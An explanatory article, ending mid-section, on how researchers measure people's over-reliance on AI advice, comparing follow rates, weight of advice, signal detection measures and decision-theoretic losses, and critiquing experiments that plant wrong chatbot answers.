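# Measuring the early stages of over-reliance on AI advice

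## What over-reliance on AI advice means and how it is studied

Over-reliance on AI advice means relying on an AI system more than its accuracy and the person's own ability warrant. Over-reliance on machines has long been a concern in aviation and other fields where people supervise them, and it is now also a concern for anyone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a contract or a piece of code. Researchers usually measure over-reliance on AI advice by the follow rate for wrong advice, which is the share of cases with incorrect advice in which the person's final answer adopts that advice. This rate depends only on the answers people submit, not on whether they examined the advice first, which is harder to observe.

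*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. The technology news site Gizmodo gave a sample of the kind of question used: if 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The right answer is 5 minutes, since each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100. Most participants could open a chat window beside the question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases. A wrong answer that researchers plant in this way is called a seeded error.

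Suppose a participant asks the chatbot about the widgets, reads "100 minutes" and submits 100. Several things may have happened in between:

- The participant did not check at all and simply copied the number.
- The participant checked without attention, skimming the rationale and moving on because it sounded right.
- The participant checked with care and still missed the error, perhaps by making the same slip as the chatbot.
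- The participant decided to defer, having judged that the chatbot was better at such puzzles and that its answer was the safer bet.

The participant may also have already arrived at 100 alone, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. That is quite likely with questions of this kind, since people with no chatbot in the first experiment answered only 45.8% of them correctly.

The submitted answer is 100 every time, so the follow rate doesn't distinguish between these people. Shaw and Nave's theory does, by listing several mental routes to an answer, from "autopilot", in which the person adopts the output without thinking for themselves, to "verify-then-adopt". But when a participant consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave count the trial as "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, even if the participant scrutinised the answer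 and missed the error. They also grant that deferring to a statistically better system can be "adaptive or even optimal".

Because of these differences, a reminder to check might help someone who copied the number but would do nothing for someone who had already checked as well as they could. The copier and the skimmer both lack critical engagement, which means examining the advice attentively enough to notice an error within one's own ability. Checking is a broader term for any act that could expose an error, such as opening a source, redoing a calculation or comparing the advice with one's own answer, even when done with little attention.

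### The judge and the adviser

Most experiments on AI advice borrow their design from research on advice between people. A "judge" makes a decision, an "adviser" offers an opinion, and the experimenter looks at what the judge does with it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that studies with an AI system as the adviser surged around 2020. These studies typically used systems that output a single label.

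In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, the participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then shows the AI's prediction with a written explanation. To make sure participants read it, the experimenters ask them to pick out the features that the AI highlighted. The participant then makes a final prediction and rates their confidence again. The reading check guards against participants skipping the advice, but it does not show that they evaluated it, since anyone can copy out the highlighted features without considering whether they support the prediction.

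That trial is sequential, meaning that the participant records an answer before seeing any advice. In a concurrent trial, the advice appears with the question. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used the sequential protocol and 4 used the concurrent one, with some using both. Researchers have good reason to prefer the sequential protocol, because the first answer lets them see whether the advice changed anything. When the advice is on the screen from the start, they can't distinguish a person who adopted "100 minutes" from one who would have written it anyway.

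The sequential design is less suited to studying whether people check advice, because it makes every participant think about the question first. Nobody can take an answer without having one of their own, which is one of the behaviours at issue. Shaw and Nave used a third design, in which participants chose whether to consult the chatbot. Shaw told the psychology news site PsyPost that showing people a ready-made "AI-generated answer" is no substitute, because the researcher then cannot see whether people open the chat, what they ask, and whether they follow or override the reply.

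The judge-and-adviser experiment fits chatbots poorly in other ways too. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment of decision, a long reply can be partly right, and many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed correct answer. They also ask what a researcher should record when a user accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation, a case the experiment has no category for.

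### Four outcomes, and some neighbouring terms

Where the advice is plainly right or wrong and the person plainly takes it or leaves it, four outcomes are possible. The usual labels are these:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An older term for accepting wrong advice is "commission error", which means acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. An "omission error" is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

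An answer in the bottom right cell counts as "appropriate" even if it is wrong. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, 7.1% of the trials in which participants consulted a wrong chatbot ended with the participant submitting a different wrong answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels. When the person and the AI are both wrong on that task, their answers will almost always differ, so the table scores nearly all of these cases as appropriate.

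Trust and reliance are easily confused. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is what a person does, and it can occur without trust, as when someone has to use a system they distrust. A stated intention to rely on a system also counts as an attitude, so *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chat-based and graphical decision aids for industrial tasks, separates "intended reliance" from behaviour.

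Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output in place of one's own search and judgement, which leads to both omission and commission errors. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. The review treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

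### The dispute over definition

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and said it could lead to failures of monitoring as well as biased decisions. Much of the later work on AI advice looks only at decisions. In a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that ten defined over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which they call the traditional view. This definition appeals to researchers because they need only the correct answers and the participants' final answers to apply it.

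Fok and Weld object that this judges people by luck. Imagine two loan applications with identical details, and an AI system that recommends approving both. A loan officer follows the advice, then one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the traditional view, the officer relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, though nothing distinguished the two at the time. Or imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain and defers to the system, that is surely sensible, yet on the traditional view it is over-reliance on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person accepts advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would. The loan example seems decisive against treating a single acceptance of wrong advice as proof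 of bad judgement. But their alternative is difficult to apply because it requires knowing how accurate the person and the system are on that kind of question, and few people know this outside the laboratory.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue in a position paper that measuring over-reliance should become central to research on language models. They define over-reliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, which also covers handing over a decision that the person should have kept. Elsewhere in the paper, they define it differently. For open-ended tasks, they suggest judging by the result and calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and misses the outcome they wanted. When they used three language models to label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, they judged by conduct and counted cases in which people relied on a system without adequate verification,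 supervision or critical evaluation.

Reports of such incidents increased as AI use spread, but this is weak evidence about individual behaviour because more use brings more reports of everything. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that direct evidence of widespread harm is limited, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid measures. That explanation is plausible, but a lack of measures is not evidence that such harm exists. They argue more convincingly that better models will not make the problem disappear, because errors become more convincing and harder to catch as they become rarer.

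Another line of criticism concerns discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that a person with AI help often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too seldom. Yet when researchers score such experiments in the traditional way, most of the loss comes from wrong recommendations that people accepted, so they conclude that people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues resolve this contradiction by separating two faults, which are following the AI more often overall than a rational decision-maker with the same information would, and following it on the wrong occasions.

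Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on seven. An ideal judge could pick out those seven from the information on the screen and would follow the AI only on them. The person also follows the AI seven times, but on four of its right answers and all three of its wrong ones. The person has relied on the AI as often as the ideal judge would, yet has accepted every error. On this account, the person discriminates badly between right and wrong advice but does not over-rely.

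The confusion affects how researchers read their results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people spot errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. If advice is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it a little more will raise that share. Tests for excessive reliance can also miss it. The current tests listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* include whether people accept advice more often than the system is accurate, and whether they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Someone who accepts 85% of all suggestions, right or wrong, from a system that is 90% accurate passes both tests despite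 accepting 85% of its errors.

Ten more of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use a narrower definition that depends on the person's answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this definition, counting over-reliance only when a person starts with the correct answer, sees wrong advice and changes their answer to match it. When the first answer and the advice agree, the researcher cannot infer reliance.

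Suppose the participant in the widget example worked out an answer of 100 minutes and then opened the chat, the chatbot agreed, and the participant submitted that answer. Suppose also that this chatbot is usually much better at such puzzles than the participant.

| Over-reliance means | Verdict on this participant |
|---|---|
| Accepting incorrect advice | Over-reliance |
| Changing a correct answer to match wrong advice | No verdict, because the first answer and the advice agree |
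| Accepting advice from a system expected to do worse than oneself (Fok and Weld) | Appropriate reliance |
| Following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would (Guo and colleagues) | No verdict, because the measure covers only disagreements, and many of them together |
| Relying without adequate verification (Ibrahim and colleagues, for incident reports) | Depends on what the participant did after reading the reply |

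Only the definition in the last row depends on what the participant does between reading the advice and submitting an answer. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide how much verification is adequate for a given task, such as a widget puzzle or a drug dose. Its advantage is that it can identify over-reliance even when the advice is correct. The traditional definition treats copying a correct answer without reading it as appropriate, even though someone who copies a wrong answer unread has behaved the same way.

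### A hypothesis about how over-reliance develops

If people can stop examining advice while it is still good, over-reliance may begin well before anyone accepts an error. For example, a person starts using a chatbot and checks its answers. Checking takes effort and turns up no errors, so the person checks less often or less carefully. Later the chatbot gives a wrong answer that they would have caught in the first week, and they accept it. The follow rate registers only this last event, but over-reliance began earlier, when the person's critical engagement fell below what the task warranted.

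This is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong at any step. Some people may never have checked the advice, in which case there is no decline to find. Others may check less, but still enough, because the system has proved reliable and the stakes are low. People who check less may start checking more again after they notice an error. And a person may check as carefully as ever but still accept a wrong answer because the error was hard to detect. Few experiments test the hypothesis directly. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score each interaction separately and that the development of reliance over time remains under-explored. Shaw and Nave's participants used the chatbot in a single session, so the study leaves open whether trust in it grows or fades with experience.

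## What the follow rate for wrong advice measures

The follow rate for wrong advice measures how often people follow the AI system's advice when it is wrong. Studies differ in which cases of AI error they count, especially when people can choose whether to ask for advice.

Suppose researchers ask 100 people a question and set a chatbot to give a wrong answer to anyone who consults it. Fifty people open the chat, and 40 of them submit its answer. The other 50 work alone, and 10 of them make the same mistake. The follow rate is 80% among people who consulted the chatbot and 40% among all participants. If the researchers count every final answer that matches the chatbot's, they get 50%, because that count includes the 10 people who never saw its answer.

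The follow rate among people who consulted the chatbot can mislead when something changes who consults it. Suppose a warning deters 20 of the more sceptical people, so only 30 open the chat, and 27 of them submit its wrong answer. The follow rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the number of people who adopted the error falls from 40 to 27.

The rate is also too coarse for studying one person closely. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, each participant received wrong advice four times, so an individual's follow rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Four responses per person are enough to compare groups of 60 people, but not to detect a gradual change in one of them. Outside the laboratory, wrong advice may be much rarer. Someone whose AI system is wrong 2% of the time would have to ask about 1,000 questions to get 20 wrong answers, which someone would then have to identify.

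### Three people with the same follow rate

Assume for now that people always follow advice they have not checked. Let c be the share of wrong-advice cases in which a person checks the advice in any way, and let d be the chance that a check leads them to reject it. The person follows wrong advice in all the unchecked cases, which make up a share 1 − c of the total. They also follow it in the checked cases where the check does not lead to rejection, which make up a share c × (1 − d). The follow rate F is the sum:

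F = (1 − c) + c × (1 − d) = 1 − c × d

The rate depends only on the product of c and d, so people who behave very differently can have the same rate. The last column of this table shows what would happen if each person checked everything and their checks stayed as effective.

| | Share of cases checked (c) | Chance that a check leads to rejection (d) | Follow rate | Follow rate if they checked everything |
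|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 60% |
| Cara | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

Ada seldom checks, but when she does she rejects every error. Checking more would solve her problem. Cara already checks everything and still accepts four errors out of five. She may be skimming, which laboratory studies that record what people look at can sometimes detect. She may also lack the knowledge to spot these errors, or notice that something looks odd and follow the advice anyway. Errors accepted for any of these reasons count toward d.

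The same ambiguity affects changes over time. Suppose Ben learns to recognise the system's typical mistakes, so d rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but he also checks half as often, so c falls from 0.5 to 0.25. His follow rate stays at 80%, so someone tracking only that rate would miss the drop in checking. The rate can also rise while a person checks as carefully as before, if a new version of the system makes subtler errors and d falls.

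A low follow rate for wrong advice doesn't prove that people evaluated the advice critically, because they can also reject advice without checking it. For example, someone who distrusts AI may ignore half of its answers without reading them and follow the rest unchecked, which gives a follow rate of 50%.

### What people would have answered alone

Some people who submit the AI's wrong answer would have given that answer without advice. Suppose 80 of 100 people with wrong advice submit the AI's answer, and 55 of 100 comparable people with no advice make the same mistake. The advice then accounts for a net 25 wrong answers. This is a net figure because the advice might have led 30 people to make the mistake while prompting five others, who would have made it on their own, to reconsider.

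It also helps to compare the net 25 with the number of people the advice could have misled. Only 45 of the 100 would have avoided this error without the advice, so a net 25 is more than half of those at risk. If all 100 would have avoided it, a net 25 would be a quarter.

The baseline has to be specific to the wrong answer in the advice. It is high for the tempting answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, such as 100 minutes for the widget puzzle, and close to zero for an arbitrary wrong number or an invented legal case. Published follow rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments that plant different kinds of error.

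After people reject wrong advice, their accuracy also depends on how well they do the task alone. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell when it is wrong. Unaided, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the system, Avery reaches 82% (10% from the AI plus 80% of the remaining 90%) and Blake reaches 55%. Both have a follow rate of zero for wrong advice, although Blake makes far more mistakes.

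Subtracting the baseline improves the estimate of what the advice caused, but it doesn't show who examined the advice. Some of the 55 people who would have been wrong anyway may have copied the answer without reading it. They might copy again on a question where their own first idea was right, and end up with a wrong answer.

### When not checking is reasonable

Checking takes time and effort, and people have a limited supply of both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a task demands more than people can process, they may default to the model's output without properly verifying it. This need not be a mistake. Let p be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and k the cost of a check in the same units. With d as before, checking pays when

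p × d × L > k

Suppose following wrong advice leads to a loss of 100, and a check costs 2 and has a 0.5 chance of catching an error. If the advice is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 on average, which is less than it costs. If the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 5 on average, which is more than it costs. The break-even error rate is 4%, and below it a sensible person who cares only about these costs would check nothing and have a follow rate of 100%.

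Making advice easier to check lowers the break-even error rate, above which checking is worthwhile. Fok and Weld give the example of deciding whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If an AI system only answers "yes", the user has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the path, the user can quickly trace the line. Reducing a check from 2 units of effort to 0.5 lowers the break-even error rate from 4% to 1%, so checking becomes worthwhile even when the error rate is 2%. Many explanations do not make checking easier. Highlighting the words in a film review that most influenced a verdict of "positive" shows how the system reached the verdict, but the reader still has to read the review to judge whether it is right.

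People can also check selectively. A user who knows that a system's "yes" answers are almost never wrong may accept all of them and check only the "no" answers. Fok and Weld describe this as one possible policy. Such a user checks few answers overall, but checks the ones that are likely to be wrong.

The formula leaves out the risk that a check makes things worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so their interventions introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. If f is the chance that a check leads someone to reject right advice, and a wrong answer costs the same however it arises, the condition becomes

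p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L > k

With a 10% error rate and f at 5%, the expected gain from checking advice falls from 5 to 0.5, which is too little to justify the check. People who are bad at telling right advice from wrong may do better not to check.

The weak point of the calculation is p, the system's error rate, because users learn it largely by checking. Suppose someone sensibly stops checking when the error rate is 2%, then moves on to harder questions where it is 10%. They now have good reason to resume checking but may have no way of knowing that. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the error it might catch, because it also updates the person's estimate of p.

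### Measures that use a first answer

In a sequential trial, where people answer before they see any advice, a researcher can compare the first answer with the last. For numerical estimates, one such comparison is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who values a car at €8,000, sees an AI estimate of €10,000 and settles on €9,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, which is the €1,000 change divided by the €2,000 gap between the first estimate and the advice. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction inverted.) Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this measure captures partial influence. But it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, or a person who weighed the evidence from one who splits every difference out of habit. It is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

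In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios for answers that are either right or wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they start wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people end up right when they start right and the advice is wrong. A perfect score is 100% on both. They argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person could not have solved the problem anyway.

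Several older ratios have names similar to these. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reports an agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the advice, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, with advice that is right on 80 of them, and changes an answer only when the AI disagrees.

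| | AI is right (80 cases) | AI is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person starts right | 50 cases, no change | 10 cases, switches to the AI's answer in 6 |
| Person starts wrong | 30 cases, switches to the AI's answer in 18 | 10 cases, no change |

From these counts, a researcher could report any of the following:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate for wrong advice | (6 + 10) ÷ 20 | 80% |
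| Agreement fraction | (50 + 18 + 6 + 10) ÷ 100 | 84% |
| Switch fraction | (18 + 6) ÷ 40 | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18 ÷ 30 | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (18 + 4) ÷ 40 | 55% |
| Final accuracy | (50 + 18 + 4) ÷ 100 | 72% |

The person changed their mind in only six of the 16 cases behind the 80% follow rate. If over-reliance means giving up a correct answer, the rate is 60%, which is 100% minus relative self-reliance. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those six cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. The AI was right in most of the 40, so a more accurate AI could lower this figure without any change in how the person treats its errors.

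Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review shows how little researchers agree on these measures. Of its 22 studies, 16 reported accuracy, 13 an over-reliance rate, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which gives each of the eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer its own label, based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. In that scheme, switching from a wrong answer to right advice is "beneficial over-reliance", whereas Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance. Raees and Papangelis want the field to standardise, and they are right that this would make results easier to compare. But it would not help separate c from d, because all these measures are calculated from answers alone.

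Schemmer and colleagues used their pair of ratios in an experiment with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, against 29.6% for those who saw only the advice. Their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, against 71.9%, and this difference was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, because following it more often would also have significantly reduced self-reliance. This conclusion is too strong, because self-reliance did fall slightly, and with standard errors of about three points in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a fall of five points.

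Measures of this kind also give high scores to people who never change their answers. Someone who never reads the advice keeps every first answer, and so scores 100% on relative self-reliance but zero on relative AI reliance. Schemmer and colleagues report the two together for this reason, but neither number shows whether the person read the advice.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Many real decisions have no first answer, because the advice is there from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work with this case and divide final accuracy into right advice that people follow and wrong advice that they override. Let a be the AI's accuracy and H the share of right advice that people follow. In a yes-or-no task,

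Accuracy = a × H + (1 − a) × (1 − F)

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who overrides wrong advice must give the right one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, therefore concludes that in a binary task with fixed advice, "appropriate reliance" equals the accuracy of the person and the AI together. A study of this type that reports better appropriate reliance is therefore reporting better accuracy.

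The experiment's 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. The plainest display gave only the AI's overall verdict, while the richest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. With the richest display, they followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The differences in overriding wrong advice across all four displays could have been due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

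The gain in accuracy depended on right advice being three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been right on half of the cars and participants had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 55.8% with the plainest display and 56.4% with the richest. In the actual study, someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a way to separate discrimination from a general readiness to follow. It uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Then

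Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Higher sensitivity means that a person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a negative bias means that they lean towards following advice. Someone who follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a sensitivity of 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and a bias of −0.77. Someone who follows 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has a sensitivity of 1.05 and a bias of 0. The two are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the first follows wrong advice twice as often because it takes more doubt to make them reject an answer.

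These formulas, applied to the pooled figures for the used-car experiment, give a low sensitivity with both the plainest display (0.31) and the richest (0.38). The bias goes from −0.31 to −0.56, so the richer display mainly made people readier to agree. Much of this effect seems to come from cases where the photographs and the specifications pointed the same way. When participants could see that the two verdicts agreed, they followed 80.0% of right advice, up from 70.8%, and overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. The agreement was not a good reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

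Sensitivity does not measure how often a person checks advice. Someone who follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice might check every answer and reject 10% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Another person with the same follow rates might check only 40% of answers, rejecting all the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones among those they check. Both have the same sensitivity and bias, but the second person accepts 60% of answers without checking them.

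### Loss from following too much and loss from following at the wrong time

Guo and colleagues also separate the amount of reliance from discrimination, but they measure both by what they cost. They start from the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements between person and AI in which the final decision goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer, whichever is better.
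- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks between them as well as the information allows.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach with the same reliance level as the real person.
- The behavioural score is what the real person achieved.

Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the behavioural score. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to put losses on different tasks on the same scale.

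For the person with 100 questions, the baseline is 80, the score from always following the AI. Suppose the information on the screen is good enough for an ideal decision-maker to pick the right side in all 40 disagreements. The benchmark is then 90, because both answers are wrong on the other ten questions. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 75%, while the real person did so in 24, or 60%. If the ideal decision-maker could follow the AI only 24 times, they would have to reject six pieces of right advice and would score 84. The real person scored 72. The person therefore lost six right answers by following the AI too rarely and twelve by following it on the wrong occasions. Dividing these by the ten-point gap between benchmark and baseline gives a reliance loss of 0.6 and a discrimination loss of 1.2.

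By this standard the person under-relies on the AI, even though their follow rate for wrong advice is 80%. A designer who looked only at the follow rate might add a warning that discourages trust in the AI, which would lower this person's reliance further.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another reanalysis, of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal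 decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. Such an experiment can hardly show whether people and AI do well together, however the participants behave.

The method depends heavily on the benchmark, which is difficult to estimate. When every case is a different piece of text, the ideal decision-maker in a simple calculation from the data always knows the right answer. Discrimination loss then includes errors that nobody could have detected from the screen. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and they report that their conclusions hold with both benchmarks.

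A large discrimination loss still has several possible causes. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may lack the motivation to process the information they are given, and that better incentives or designs that force them to think might help. But people may equally have tried and failed, which would produce the same final answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cannot distinguish people who saw a disagreement and ignored it from people who never noticed it, because it kept participants on each listing for at least 20 seconds but did not record whether they viewed the separate verdicts. Raees and Papangelis similarly complain that researchers across the wider literature introduce features meant to make people engage with AI advice but barely measure how people engage with those features.

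## Experiments that plant wrong answers in AI advice

A researcher who plants errors in AI advice knows which answers are wrong and can decide at random who sees them. If people shown wrong advice then do worse than people shown correct advice, the advice caused the difference. Planted errors are therefore a good way to measure how strongly advice influences answers, but they give weaker evidence about whether people examined the advice.

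### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave gave each participant seven puzzles like the widget one, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people override a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could open ChatGPT beside each puzzle. The chatbot gave the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise. In the table, a trial is one participant answering one puzzle.

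| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which participants consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Consulted trials in which they followed it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| All trials in which they consulted and followed it | 50.4% | 42.1% |
| Accuracy across all trials | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Difference from people working alone (45.8%) | +25.2 points | −14.3 points |

The follow rate of about 80% covers only the trials in which participants opened the chat. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, an outlet of the business school where both researchers work, Shaw also limited the figure to these trials but rounded it up, saying that people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time". The paper's abstract rounds the loss of accuracy to 15 points.

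Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments with an extra online sample of 81 people, for 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. (The four samples add up to 1,375 participants, three more than reported.) When participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it in 73.2% of trials, overruled it with the right answer in 19.7%, and gave a different wrong answer in the rest.

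### From answers adopted to answers lost

When the chatbot was wrong in the first experiment, participants adopted its answer in 42 of every 100 trials but lost only 14 right answers per 100. The gap is wide because even people working alone missed 54% of the puzzles.

In some of the 100 trials, participants did not consult the chatbot, and a closed chat window should have had little effect on those answers. If it had none, the whole loss comes from the 52.8% of trials in which they did consult it, which works out to 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 right answers lost per 100 consultations. Participants followed the wrong advice in 80 of those 100 consultations, so on balance they lost about one right answer for every three times they followed it.

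The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of 25.2 ÷ 0.544, or about 46 right answers per 100 consultations. Averaged over both kinds of trial, participants with access to the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people working alone. The chatbot helped even though it was wrong half the time, because most of its errors were ones participants would have made without it.

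The choice of errors also undermines one of the easiest ways to check advice, which is to compare it with one's own first answer. If someone's first answer to the widget puzzle is 100 minutes, this check would favor a wrong reply of 100 over the correct reply of 5. Some participants who followed wrong advice may therefore have checked it and found that it matched their own answer.

The two follow rates give a sensitivity of 0.62 and a bias of −1.14 on the signal-detection measures introduced earlier. Participants had a strong tendency to accept the chatbot's answers, but they rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers compared with 7.3% of the right ones. At least some of them must therefore have evaluated the reply or already worked out the puzzle.

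### The case for cognitive surrender

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave named two signatures of cognitive surrender: people given wrong AI answers do worse than they would without AI, and they are also more confident. Shaw added that the puzzles are simple enough for people to verify an answer easily. If a little arithmetic could have caught the errors, participants who missed them presumably didn't try very hard.

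The loss of accuracy is real, but participants who deliberately deferred to the chatbot, not knowing it was rigged, would have shown it too. Nothing suggests that participants in the first two experiments earned more for right answers, so they also had little reason to check. Nave accepts part of this argument. He told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Shaw told PsyPost that the key issue is calibration, meaning that people should know when the AI is doing their thinking for them. But an experiment that hides how often the chatbot is wrong can't show whether people are well calibrated to the chatbots they normally use.

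The evidence on confidence has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether participants looked for the chatbot's errors. In the first experiment, participants rated their overall confidence at the end, from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer. The average was 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it was not, with no significant difference between trials where the chatbot was right and trials where it was wrong. These ratings suggest that many participants did not notice the errors, but someone who checks an answer badly may be as confident as someone who never checks.

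Shaw and Nave's theory predicts other signs of surrender, including acceptance without critical analysis and shorter justifications, but they did not ask participants for justifications. The methods section mentions response times as an outcome, but the main results include neither response times nor any measure of checking. The experiments clearly measure only how often people follow a wrong chatbot after consulting it, although Nave told Knowledge at Wharton that the paper offers "a very clear method of measuring cognitive surrender".

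The label for the opposite behaviour is also questionable. When participants overruled a wrong chatbot and answered correctly, Shaw and Nave called this "cognitive offloading", which they define as strategically delegating part of one's thinking. But someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone has delegated very little. Someone who carefully checks a right answer before accepting it fits neither category, because Shaw and Nave sorted only the trials with wrong advice.

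### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second and third experiments tested whether circumstances change how people treat the advice. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which measured unaided performance. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had no limit. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The table adds the sensitivity and bias implied by each pair of follow rates.

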